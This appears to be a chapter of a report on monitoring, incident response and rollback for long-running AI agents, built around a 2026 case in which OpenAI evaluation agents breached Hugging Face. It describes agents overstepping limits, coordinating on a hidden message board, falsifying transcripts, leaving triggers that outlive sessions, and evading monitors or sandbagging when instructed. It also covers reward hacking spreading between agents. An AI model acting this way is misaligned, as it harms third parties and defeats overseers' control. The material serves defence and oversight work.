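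A monitor's coverage matters as much as its accuracy. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations from which agents attacked Hugging Face. The company says its current monitoring system would have paged staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

### What the chain of thought reveals

An agent's actions often don't show why it took them. If an agent connects to a popular website, a monitor can't tell from the network log whether the agent is doing research or starting an attack. The agent's chain of thought can reveal its purpose, sometimes before it has done anything harmful.

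OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the agents' reasoning during the attack. One agent wrote that it was using a leaked key against a third party, "potentially outside intended scope". Another recognised that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, but dropped the objection when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A monitor with only the tool calls would have recorded a pause followed by more activity. The reasoning shows that the agent knew the limit and accepted permission from another agent that had no authority to give it.

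Auto mode withholds the agent's explanations from its reviewer. A run monitor can instead read the agent's reasoning. A stated plan to bypass a limit should raise suspicion, but a claim that an action is authorised should not lower it unless the operator's own instructions confirm the claim.

When the reasoning is unavailable, the monitor has to infer the agent's purpose from its actions. This usually takes more steps, so the alert comes later. Mistakes are also harder to distinguish from deliberate attempts, which affects whether the operator should correct one instruction or stop the run. Many operators are in this position because they receive only a summary.

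The provider can monitor the full version for them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced such monitoring for all customer use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. But the provider normally can't see the manufacturer's cloud bill or mail log, so it can still miss a machine that a script rented separately.

The same overview reports that Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning.

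These tests measure what Astra can do when instructed, rather than what it tends to do. Its behaviour outside them seems to have improved. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misalignment as Sol. But if the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in a revision six days after publication, cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and should be considered alongside the limits of monitoring.

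### Looking for behaviour that nobody has described

Most monitors look for known kinds of misconduct. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) looks for unfamiliar kinds by comparing groups of runs, such as all the runs of one model or all the runs of one task.

Their tool splits each run into single actions. A language model summarises every action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why, leaving out names and other details of the particular task. The tool then places the summaries on a map where similar actions lie close together. For each point on the map, it calculates:

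**difference = density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions**

If a point has a density of 3 for a new model and 0.4 and 0.2 for two older ones, the new model's density is 2.7 above their average. A person reviews actions from areas with large differences first and decides whether they are harmful, because an unusual action may be a better way to work.

The researchers tried the tool on three collections totaling more than 63,000 actions. In Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite missing code, they found that some agents were copying the original code from the project's stored history. After the maintainers removed that history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models also lost points.

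On average, a reviewer who followed the tool's order reached the first confirmed misconduct within four actions in every collection. With a random order, it took 6, 29 and 91 actions. These figures don't measure how much misconduct the tool misses.

The method needs a suitable comparison. Misconduct equally common in every group doesn't stand out, and a single bad run may not be enough to form a visible cluster. The manufacturer could compare this weekend's run with those of previous weekends, but an error that the agent makes every weekend would look normal. The tool analyzes runs after they finish, so it mainly helps the operator decide what a live monitor should look for next time.

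Even adding examples of cheating to a monitor's instructions needs testing. The researchers added six to the instructions of several monitors and compared the monitors at a false alarm rate of 5%. The share of cheating runs caught rose from 36% to 44% for GPT-4.1 but fell from 86% to 58% for the much stronger GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers suggest that the examples may have led the stronger model to focus on those patterns.

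### What gets lost between stages

Over a weekend-long run, the harness condenses the history, saves notes to memory, hands tasks to child agents, and sometimes restores an earlier state after an error. Each of these steps can change the information the agent has to work with, and a log of tool calls doesn't record any of this.

If the operator tells the supplier agent never to contact a particular firm, but the harness drops that instruction when it condenses the history, the agent's later email to the firm will look like any other. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite tests in which condensing kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. If the harness restores an earlier state, including an approval that the agent has already used, one permission can authorise two payments.

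They propose a record for every transfer. It states where the content came from, how far to trust it, which constraints were in force before and after, and how often the agent had used each approval. They tested this on 240 simulated runs, half of them with a deliberate fault:

| Record | Faulty runs detected | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% |
| Standard OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% |
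| Transfer records with fixed checks | 91.7% | 0% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% |

The standard spans produced so many false alarms because they contained no lasting record of approvals, so properly approved actions looked suspicious. The fixed checks missed only cases where a reworded summary dropped a constraint but kept all the names and identifiers. The full records also identified the exact step where the fault began in 98.3% of faulty runs, compared with 10.8% for the spans.

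Shah and Kathrotia chose faults that occur during transfers and designed the new records to capture them, so the comparison favours those records. The results don't show how common such faults are in real runs, and 120 clean runs are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 2% or 3%. But the fixed checks typically add less than a tenth of a millisecond per transfer, and a missing constraint is hard to find any other way.

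### Duties left undone

If the supplier agent finishes its table but leaves a rented machine running, its mistake is failing to shut the machine down. An action reviewer has nothing to block, because each action the agent took was fine.

*Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such a duty an obligation. In one example, an agent added a "remember me" option to a website's login but no check for expired sessions, so an old login could remain valid for too long. Among coding runs that produced working software with the model GLM-5.3, 57% left a safety duty undone and 30% contained a forbidden action. The tasks came from a security test, and an AI model labeled the runs, so these are not rates for ordinary work.

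They then built a test of 240 runs that two experienced engineers had checked. Half the runs had at least one unfulfilled duty. Of 14 existing models, the best found 49% of the unfulfilled duties. The three models designed as safety monitors found at most 6%, probably because their training focuses on forbidden content and actions.

Five leading models found a smaller share of the duties in a run when more actions followed the point at which the earliest duty arose. They found an average of 43% when at most four actions followed, and 25% when more than 16 did. The supplier agent might make thousands of calls between renting a machine and finishing the task.

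A small model that Feng and colleagues trained on 40,000 artificial runs found 58% of the duties and wrongly flagged 11% of the clean runs, compared with 21% for Claude Opus 4.8, the best existing model. When a coding agent received the small model's list before finishing, it completed 15.1% of 186 tasks securely, up from 6.5%, but most tasks were still insecure or unfinished.

Operators can avoid relying on a model's memory for duties they can foresee. When the agent rents a machine, M-1, the harness can add "switch off M-1" to a list and refuse to close the run until the cloud provider confirms that the machine is off. A model then only has to look for duties that nobody anticipated.

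### Why groups need their own signals

When several agents share a task, each run may look acceptable while the group fails. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep costs under a limit that made this impossible, so they had to choose a compromise.

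With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agents' software. For two older models, the gaps were one and five points. In a second task, building a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A model's behaviour on its own therefore doesn't predict how a team of its copies will behave.

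The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a shared problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the combined software, discover that it missed patients, and try to fix it. Single agents scored 24 percentage points higher on average across the models, but the difference fell to four points after accounting for these behaviours. This statistical association is based on an AI model's reading of the transcripts and was weaker in the news task.

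Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the whole result and was allowed to change any part of it. The useful signal for a monitor is whether anyone has tested the combined product, which it cannot determine from any single agent's transcript.

Misconduct can also spread within groups of agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. About 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

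Cheating spread between agents even when it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 34% of the agents that then saw it cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted.

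The effect varied widely. Most of the experiments used one small OpenAI model, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in the large networks none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Even so, a monitor that treats each cheat as a separate event would miss the common source. It can find that source only if the log records which agents read which shared files.

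The message board that agents used before the Hugging Face attack illustrates the same difficulty. OpenAI found that such communication often began when one agent left a note for itself. The notes became a way to coordinate only when other agents answered.

| Group signal | Possible problem | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tested the combined result | Each agent is relying on the others | The work isn't finished |
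| An unusual method appears in several runs | Agents are copying a cheat | The method is better |
| Separate runs use the same storage location | Agents are communicating without permission | They need the same software package |

### Can a model watch its own kind?

Most run monitors are language models, often closely related to the agents they watch. If an agent doesn't recognise that an action is wrong, a copy of it may not either. A monitor might also recognise the problem and deliberately not report it. Wijk and colleagues had a related problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it searched.

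A model can detect misconduct that it also commits. In Vaid's experiment, the agents and their reviewer were the same model, yet the reviewer rejected nearly every cheat the agents wrote. The reviewer didn't have to solve a problem itself, so it had less reason to excuse the shortcut. This was an easy case, though, because the cheats were short and broke a written rule.

Some blind spots come from missing information instead. In the Hodoscope study, Claude Opus 4.6 was shown an agent looking up an answer in a project's history and called this routine. It recognised the cheat after reading a report that explained the problem. An unrelated model without that report might have made the same mistake.

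A less similar monitor can also be a weaker one. In the Hodoscope tests, GPT-4.1 caught less than half as many cheating runs as GPT-5.4-mini at the same false alarm rate. It makes more sense to use a strong model as the main monitor and add checks that fail for different reasons, such as activation classifiers, fixed rules and the cloud provider's records. An agent could still deliberately conceal its actions, but it would have to evade all of these at once.

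A second monitor helps only when it catches harmful runs that the first misses. If each monitor misses 20% of harmful runs, together they miss 4% if their misses are independent and 20% if they miss the same runs. An operator can measure the overlap by giving both monitors 50 recorded runs with known harmful actions. If each misses ten and eight of those are the same, together they still miss 16%.

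## How quickly must someone act on an alert, and what can be undone?

Even a good monitor's alert stops nothing until someone acts on it. OpenAI staff noticed related activity three times before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The evaluations that led to the attack went ahead anyway, and OpenAI learned of its own role nine days after the break-in began.

Before an unintended action ends, a system has to record it, and people have to notice it, understand what it means, and stop the agent. At OpenAI, these steps happened weeks apart and partly in different teams.

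### Seventy days from first message to disclosure

OpenAI gives the times of the main events in its technical report on the incident. The agents were working on training tasks and security tests, and OpenAI meant them to work separately. Some began leaving notes on an internal server that supplied software packages, and the notes grew into the message board.

| Date | Event | Days since first message |
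|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | 0 |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | 14 |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | 46 |
| 4 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out the server | 53 |
| 5 July | Responders open a security incident | 54 |
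| 7 July | Security evaluations resume | 56 |
| 11 July | Agents breach Hugging Face | 60 |
| 19 July | A new alert arrives; responders begin stopping runs | 68 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the breach | 69 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement | 70 |

Recording worked best, since OpenAI could later date the first message to the minute. But agents falsified some transcripts, and the records also have gaps. Fortune (2026) asked why OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of the agents' activity logs.

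It took about two weeks to notice the problem. By 27 June, on-call staff also knew that agents were using the server as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. Staff could then recommend stopping the run, so the detection delay was at most 46 days. An operator who measured only that delay would have considered the problem solved on 27 June, but the agents kept going and breached Hugging Face 14 days later.

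At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, an agent obtained secrets from one of Hugging Face's servers. The alert that started OpenAI's response came more than eight days later, at 12:03 on 19 July, and concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI discovered its connection to the break-in on 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company.

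By then the attack had long since died down without OpenAI's intervention. Wijk and colleagues say activity dropped on 12 July because many of the runs had ended and the agents had not found what they were looking for.

### Why the warnings did not stop the agents

OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not cover these evaluations, so the early warnings came from an observant team, a network alert and a broken server. An internal team had seen the message board in use in late May, and on-call staff had identified it on 27 June, but the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about it or understand its significance.

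The responders took the compromised server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the known weaknesses and rebuilt the server, which also wiped the message board. The evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, and by that afternoon they had started a new board.

The repair did not change the models that had attacked the server or the tasks that had led them to do so. OpenAI later found that the evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

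*OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security advisory firm IANS, emphasises the missed warning signs. That criticism is fair. The agents also used previously unknown weaknesses, which better communication would not have closed, but anyone who had known about the events of May, June and July together would have had a strong reason to keep the evaluations switched off.

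OpenAI is now defining which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may pause a run or approve its restart. A small operator could get some of the same benefit from a shared list of incidents, searchable by run and by system. With such a list, whoever opened the 5 July incident would have found the two earlier warnings about the same server.

### Would OpenAI's current monitoring have caught it?

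OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents described their plans openly in their reasoning and had regained internet access about 76 hours before the first Hugging Face secrets leaked. A page at any time in the first 52 of those hours would have come more than a day before the leak.

The claim is weaker evidence of how the system would handle a new kind of incident. OpenAI states that it used hindsight from its investigation to make its monitor better at catching the behaviours involved. This refers to the monitor it used to review old runs, and OpenAI does not say whether the deployed system received the same changes. If the deployed system did, OpenAI tested it on the same incident that had informed those changes.

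OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate. The July evaluations launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000 and the monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of their runs, responders would have received 20 false alarms from these evaluations alone. After several of those, they might have treated the real alert as routine.

The claim's biggest weakness is that it covers only noticing a problem. A real alert reached on-call staff two weeks before the breach, but the run continued. An earlier alert would have helped only if the people who received it had understood the danger and acted.

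The same caution applies to OpenAI's preliminary finding that its action reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. A fairer test of either system would use incidents that played no part in its design. OpenAI could run an unchanged monitor on cases that outsiders discovered, and publish how many the monitor caught and how many harmless runs it flagged.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

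OpenAI also now expects responders paged about one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The main improvement is that the new rule makes pausing the default when an alert is severe and responders have confirmed the activity. On 27 June, the run continued because the responders saw no need to stop it. They had confirmed that the activity was real, so under the new rule the same alert should lead to a pause if OpenAI classes it as severe.

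The rule could also have made a large difference on 19 July. Responders began stopping runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents used stolen credentials at 14:43 to read 956 secrets from the company's store of passwords and keys. A pause at 12:33 would have prevented this if it had reached every agent involved.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, reacted faster to a similar problem. On 28 July, its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers during evaluations of OpenAI models. According to OpenAI, the institute stopped the related evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour. That hour does not include the time the agents were active before detection.

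But many kinds of harm take much less than 30 minutes:

| Case | Harm within 30 minutes |
|---|---|
| PocketOS | Complete after nine seconds |
| Hugging Face secrets | On the agents' message board after 26 minutes |
| Accounting agent, at $833 a minute | About $25,000 |
| DN42, at $4.54 a minute | About $136 |
| Supplier agent's five machines, at $20 an hour | $10 |

In the Hugging Face case, even if staff had been paged at the moment of the leak, a pause 30 minutes later would have come four minutes after the secrets appeared on the board. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, so the notification and the pause could together take an hour.

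OpenAI is working on software to end an evaluation when nobody answers a page, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. A small operator needs automatic pausing from the start, because nobody at the manufacturer will answer a page at 11 p.m. on Friday. The harness can pause the supplier agent immediately and let the operator decide whether to resume. A false alarm may waste some working time, so the operator should reserve automatic pausing for signals such as an unapproved recipient or an attempt to get around a refusal. A deletion that takes seconds could finish before the pause takes effect, so it still needs a check before it runs.

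### Searching the logs months later

If nobody acts at the time, an operator can still search the logs later and warn the people affected. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Reviewing Its Agents' Activity Costs Over $500,000 a Day* (2026), drawing on the Guardian's reporting and OpenAI's own post, describes OpenAI doing this with 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records. OpenAI calculated that if the records were all plain English text, one person reading nonstop would need about 66 million years to finish them.

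The company is working back through its records month by month, with help from AI models, to find cases in which its models changed websites or took actions involving passwords and other credentials. Thirty days of searching cost over $15 million, at more than $500,000 a day.

The search has found real cases, and by late September OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations that its agents had targeted them. Some of these may not have been break-ins, because OpenAI also sends a notice when it is unclear whether the information was private.

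In the first Australian case to become public, an agent researching public spending on medicines got into a portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers the Medicare health scheme, on 18 June, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the agent did not reach anyone's medical records.

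According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, after about 58 days, while reviewing older runs. It waited roughly 26 more days, until 10 September (day 84), to notify the agency because it wanted to complete its investigation first. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

The warning went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. They read it on 11 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays in Canberra. A notice to an outsider is also an alert, so the sender should address it to a named security contact and request a reply.

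In a later case, OpenAI gave notice much faster once it had discovered the problem, but discovery still took months. In June, its agents accessed a New South Wales government website and non-public historical data on bushfires. OpenAI discovered this on 29 September, at least 91 days later, and told the state government after a 48-hour review.

No one can tell from the review how much it missed. In early September, Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had used public traces to find further agent activity. Agents had made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher and exchanged more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites. Public traces like these can reveal actions that are missing from the operator's logs or that the operator overlooked when searching them.

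Most operators will never have to search 50 petabytes, but they face the same problem on a smaller scale. If the supplier agent's action log has a field for recipients, the operator can quickly list everyone who may need a warning.

### Stopping everything a run has started

An agent can leave things behind that work without it, so ending the model's session may not end the run. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had set up automatic triggers to send information to the message board after the agents had finished. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator access.

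OpenAI's clean-up took more than a week. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages, and shut down six sets of programs. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of models involved. They then found another version still in light use and shut it down on 29 July.

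For the supplier agent, a full stop would involve these steps:

| Step | What the operator does | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Block new actions | Has the harness refuse every tool call | The log shows only refusals |
| Revoke credentials | Cancels the agent's cloud, email and payment keys, and any keys or accounts it created | A harmless request with each old key fails |
| Halt child agents | Ends every run whose parent-run field leads back to this one | No related run is active |
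| Cancel scheduled jobs | Removes timers, queued emails and scripts due to run later | The job list and mail queue are empty |
| Release rented machines | Saves any evidence, then switches the machines off | The cloud provider lists no running machines |

The operator must first block new actions, because otherwise the agent could start new children while the operator is ending the old ones. The operator also needs a separate administrator account to switch off the machines, because the harness can't use the agent's cloud key to do so once that key is invalid.

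Revoking a key does not always end access immediately, because some systems accept an access token until it expires. During the OpenAI incident, agents obtained tokens that were valid for a year. The operator should therefore test each old credential and ask the cloud provider, rather than the agent, what is still running.

Cleaning up can destroy evidence. OpenAI preserved its compromised server's storage before rebuilding the server, and a small operator can copy a machine's disk before deleting the machine. If copying takes an hour, a machine rented at $4 an hour costs another $4, but without the copy, nobody may be able to tell what the agent did.

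### Restoring files from snapshots

A snapshot is a saved copy of files, or of a whole machine, at a particular moment. If an agent later damages something, the operator can restore the copy and lose only the changes made since then.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets agents use snapshots themselves. The system saves the agent's working folder and its context (the text the model is working from) each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier snapshot. The system then restores the files and context together and adds a note about what went wrong.

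On 82 long engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% when it could only carry on from where it was, and 87.8% with AgentRewind. The researchers also gave 50 failed runs two further attempts each from the same point. Carrying on rescued 8% of the runs, and rewinding rescued 30%.

In one task, an agent had to preserve six deliberately damaged test files, but it ran a command with the wrong setting and overwrote them with working files. An agent that carried on after the mistake made new damaged files, but their contents did not match the originals. Another agent restarted from the beginning 26 times, recovering the originals each time but losing its completed repairs, and never met every requirement. An agent using AgentRewind returned to the moment before the command, kept its repairs and finished the task.

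Restoring only part of the state can be worse than not rewinding. When the system restored the context but not the files, the agent had no record of changes that were still in its folder, and the success rate fell to 43.9%. If an operator restores files by hand, the agent's context will still include work that no longer exists. The operator should tell the agent what has changed or start a new run.

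The tests gave the agents more help than they would get in real work. After every submission, a program reported the first requirement the agent had failed. The supplier agent would get no such message after misreading a price, so it would have no reason to rewind. The tests also measured how many tasks the agents finished, not how much harm they avoided.

AgentRewind restores only the working folder, so it cannot undo a network request or a call to an outside service. If the supplier agent emails 50 suppliers and then returns to a snapshot taken before the emails, the suppliers still have them, and the agent may send them again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that several recent studies found this problem in systems that do not record which external actions they have already taken. The action log should therefore stay outside the snapshot, so that restoring the agent's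 files does not erase the record of what it sent.

### Delaying deletion

A deletion is easy to reverse if the storage service hides the data first and erases it later. If the service had hidden PocketOS's database for a week before erasing it, the nine-second deletion would have caused an outage, but the data would have been recoverable.

The waiting period must be longer than the time it takes to notice the loss. If the supplier agent deletes a price file at 11 p.m. on Friday and the operator looks for it at 9 a.m. on Monday, a 24-hour waiting period is too short, but seven days is ample. The agent's credential must also not let it empty the holding area or shorten the waiting period.

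A drawback of delayed deletion is that hidden data still takes up space. The agent that destroyed weeks of experimental results was trying to free space on a full disk. With delayed deletion, the disk would have stayed full, and the agent might have gone on to delete more. The harness should tell the agent that deleted files will not free up space right away. Operators who delete personal data at a customer's request also need a way to erase it permanently.

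The same idea works for messages. If the mail gateway holds each email for 15 minutes, a monitor has that long to cancel it. After that, no technical measure can reliably recall the message.

### Compensating for outside effects

When an agent has changed something outside the operator's systems, the usual remedy is a compensating action, a new action that offsets the old one, such as cancelling an order. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines a rollback as a return to an earlier saved state combined with compensating actions for whatever has already taken effect.

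*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes software that runs compensating actions automatically. It logs each tool call before and after the call runs. When it detects an error, it goes through the log in reverse order. For each call, it looks up the matching compensating action, takes the details it needs from the original call and its result, and runs the action.

The reverse order matters because later actions often depend on earlier ones. Suppose the supplier agent opens an account with a supplier and then uses it to order a $45 sample. The software should cancel the order before closing the account, because it might have no way to cancel the order once the account is closed.

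A compensating action can fail. The supplier may refuse the cancellation or charge a fee, or may already have shipped the sample. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares recent recovery systems, including one that combines local snapshots with compensating actions. None of them removes the need to check afterwards what outside services did.

Few systems offer any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found a rollback mechanism in only 27, or about 6%. Mechanisms for undoing outside effects, such as payments, were the rarest. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends that operators test their rollback procedure in advance. The manufacturer could have the agent rent a small machine and overwrite a dummy price file, then time how long it takes to undo both.

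### What nobody can take back

Even a successful recovery usually leaves something behind:

| Action | Best remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrites a file | Restore a snapshot | Changes since the snapshot are lost |
| Deletes a database | Cancel the deletion during the waiting period | The outage |
| Rents a machine | Switch it off | The money already spent |
| Orders a sample | Cancel or return it | Possible fees and the supplier's wasted time |
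| Emails a wrong price | Send a correction | The recipient has read the first email |
| Exposes a key | Revoke it | Anything someone did with it first |
| Reveals a confidential discount | Ask the recipient to delete it | The recipient knows the discount |

Leaked information is the hardest thing to recover. Hugging Face could replace the credentials that OpenAI's agents had taken, but it could not take back the four private collections of its code that they had also downloaded. OpenAI also acted too late when it withdrew its model's post about the training contest.

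*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* advises operators to identify irreversible effects before switching on a new version of an agent, and to control those effects more strictly. In the supplier run, these are the emails, the website forms and the purchases. Restoring a snapshot or responding quickly on Saturday morning would not undo them, so the harness has to check them on Friday night before they leave the company.

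## What can outsiders see, and what must operators keep by law?

The supplier agent does some of its work on other companies' systems, and nobody there has the manufacturer's action log. Suppose a faulty script makes the agent load one supplier's price page 20 times a second at 2 a.m. on Saturday. The supplier's server records the time, page and network address of each request, along with whatever name the visiting software reports. If the agent runs on a rented machine, the address belongs to the cloud provider. These records don't reliably show whether a person, an ordinary script or an agent sent the requests, or whom to call about them.

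The supplier can block the address, but the agent can still do the same to the next supplier on its list. Hugging Face was in a similar position in July 2026, when it announced a break-in at the company four days before OpenAI linked its own agents to the incident. The members of DN42 at least knew whose agent they were dealing with, because the agent had named its user in a public post.

### The 2024 proposal

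*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed three ways to give outsiders and regulators more information about who uses agents, where, how and why. An agent identifier lets other parties see that they are dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. Real-time monitoring lets the company hosting the agent, or the provider of a tool the agent uses, flag and stop harmful behaviour as it happens. Activity logs help investigators trace the cause of such behaviour afterwards.

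The designer of an identifier has to decide which of the agent's actions carry it, who can read it, and whether it names a particular agent or only shows that an agent is involved. For example, a purchase might need an identifier even if a page load does not. The identifier could also link to an "agent card" that lists the underlying model, its safety test results, the agent's permissions and the people responsible for the agent. A bank could then refuse a transfer from an agent that had not passed a security test.

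Monitoring doesn't require storage, since a filter can block a message without keeping a copy. Some companies prefer this because they don't want a provider to keep their confidential prompts, but it leaves investigators with little to read. Chan and colleagues mention a "no-logging" option from Google that kept logs for only 72 hours. Under that limit, a record made at 11 p.m. on Friday would be deleted at 11 p.m. on Monday, 14 hours after the manufacturer's operator got back to work.

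They also warn about the proposal's dangers. If agents handle someone's shopping, travel and letters, a record of what the agents do is close to a record of that person's life, and governments or companies could abuse it. Cloud providers could check whether large groups of agents carry identifiers, but a handful of firms dominate the cloud market and would learn a lot about everyone else. And if banks and shops accepted only agents from approved companies, people would have to use those companies even if their logging was intrusive.

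To limit these dangers, Chan and colleagues suggest giving regulators summary statistics where possible, and identifiable logs only when regulators have a strong reason. Websites could require identifiers only for risky activities. A non-profit could certify identifiers for free, as Let's Encrypt does for websites, so that small operators would not depend on a large company. Chan and colleagues report no experiments, and they call for more research before these measures become compulsory.

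Developers have since built a lot of monitoring and logging, including OpenAI's layered monitors and OpenTelemetry's common format. But any agent identifier recorded in OpenTelemetry's format stays in the operator's records, where the supplier can't read it. An agent can identify itself to outsiders by signing its web requests. HTTP Message Signatures, a 2024 internet standard, defines how to do this, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began using it in 2025. AIP, the protocol that puts spending ceilings in credentials, also gives agents a signed identity.

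### Reporting a runaway agent

Suppose the manufacturer registers its agent with an issuer, which could be the model provider or an independent certifier. The issuer stores the manufacturer's contact details and publishes a public key for the agent. The harness adds an identifier to every request and signs the request with the matching secret key. The supplier's server checks the signature with the public key, and nobody can forge the signature without the secret key.

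At 2 a.m., the supplier's software detects 20 requests a second with the same valid identifier and reports the identifier and request times to the issuer. The issuer looks up the agent and either pauses it or alerts the manufacturer. If the agent stops ten minutes after the surge starts, the supplier's server will have handled 12,000 requests. If the agent continues until the operator returns at 9 a.m. on Monday, the total will be almost four million.

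Only the issuer can match the identifier to a customer, so the supplier never has to learn the manufacturer's name. This removes part of the privacy problem. But the issuer has to act on reports at any hour. A public inbox that staff check once a day, like the one that received OpenAI's warning in Australia, would be too slow.

A valid signature proves only that someone with the secret key signed the request. It doesn't show that the agent is behaving well, and a misbehaving agent's requests may be unsigned. The harness can sign only the requests that pass through it, so a script on a rented machine might send unsigned ones. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face by routes that the company had meant to block, so their requests would probably have lacked a signature added at the approved exit. Someone who runs a downloadable model for a criminal purpose can leave the identifier out.

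A website could refuse unsigned requests for risky actions, such as payments. Chan and colleagues point out that an agent might then use the site as a person would, or present forged identity documents. A missing identifier therefore doesn't show that a human sent the request. Identifiers are most useful when an honest operator's agent goes wrong but keeps using its normal connection, as in the 2 a.m. example.

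### Who holds which records

Even with an identifier, nobody has a complete account of what an agent did:

| Party | Usually has | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts, full reasoning and the tool calls the model requested | What a script did once it started; the cloud bill |
| Operator | The transcript, approvals and bills | Full reasoning, if the provider withholds it; effects on other people's servers |
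| Tool provider, such as a cloud company | Requests to its own service and the account that made them | The operator's instructions; what the agent did with other tools |
| Affected website | The requests it received and the damage | Who sent them and why |

Without an identifier, the supplier would have to trace the 2 a.m. requests by asking the cloud provider which customer had rented the machine at that address. The manufacturer could then match the machine to a run in its action log. If the log didn't show why the agent wrote the script, the model provider's copy of the reasoning might. Each of these companies may have good reasons to refuse, including its customers' privacy, and the search can also fail if one of the logs has been deleted.

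Chan and colleagues recommend that both the company hosting the agent and the tool provider keep logs, because the host learns more about the agent's overall behaviour and the tool provider learns more about what the tool did. Using the same identifier in all the records would make them much easier to match, but it would not give the supplier any right to see them.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) compares this with an old problem in law and economics, in which someone who acts for another person knows more about the work than that person does. The usual remedies include monitoring and penalties, but Kolt argues that these may work poorly on agents that act very fast, in large numbers and for reasons that people can't interpret. The supplier has even less information than the manufacturer, and has no contract with the manufacturer that could require it to keep records.

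### Binding rules in the EU

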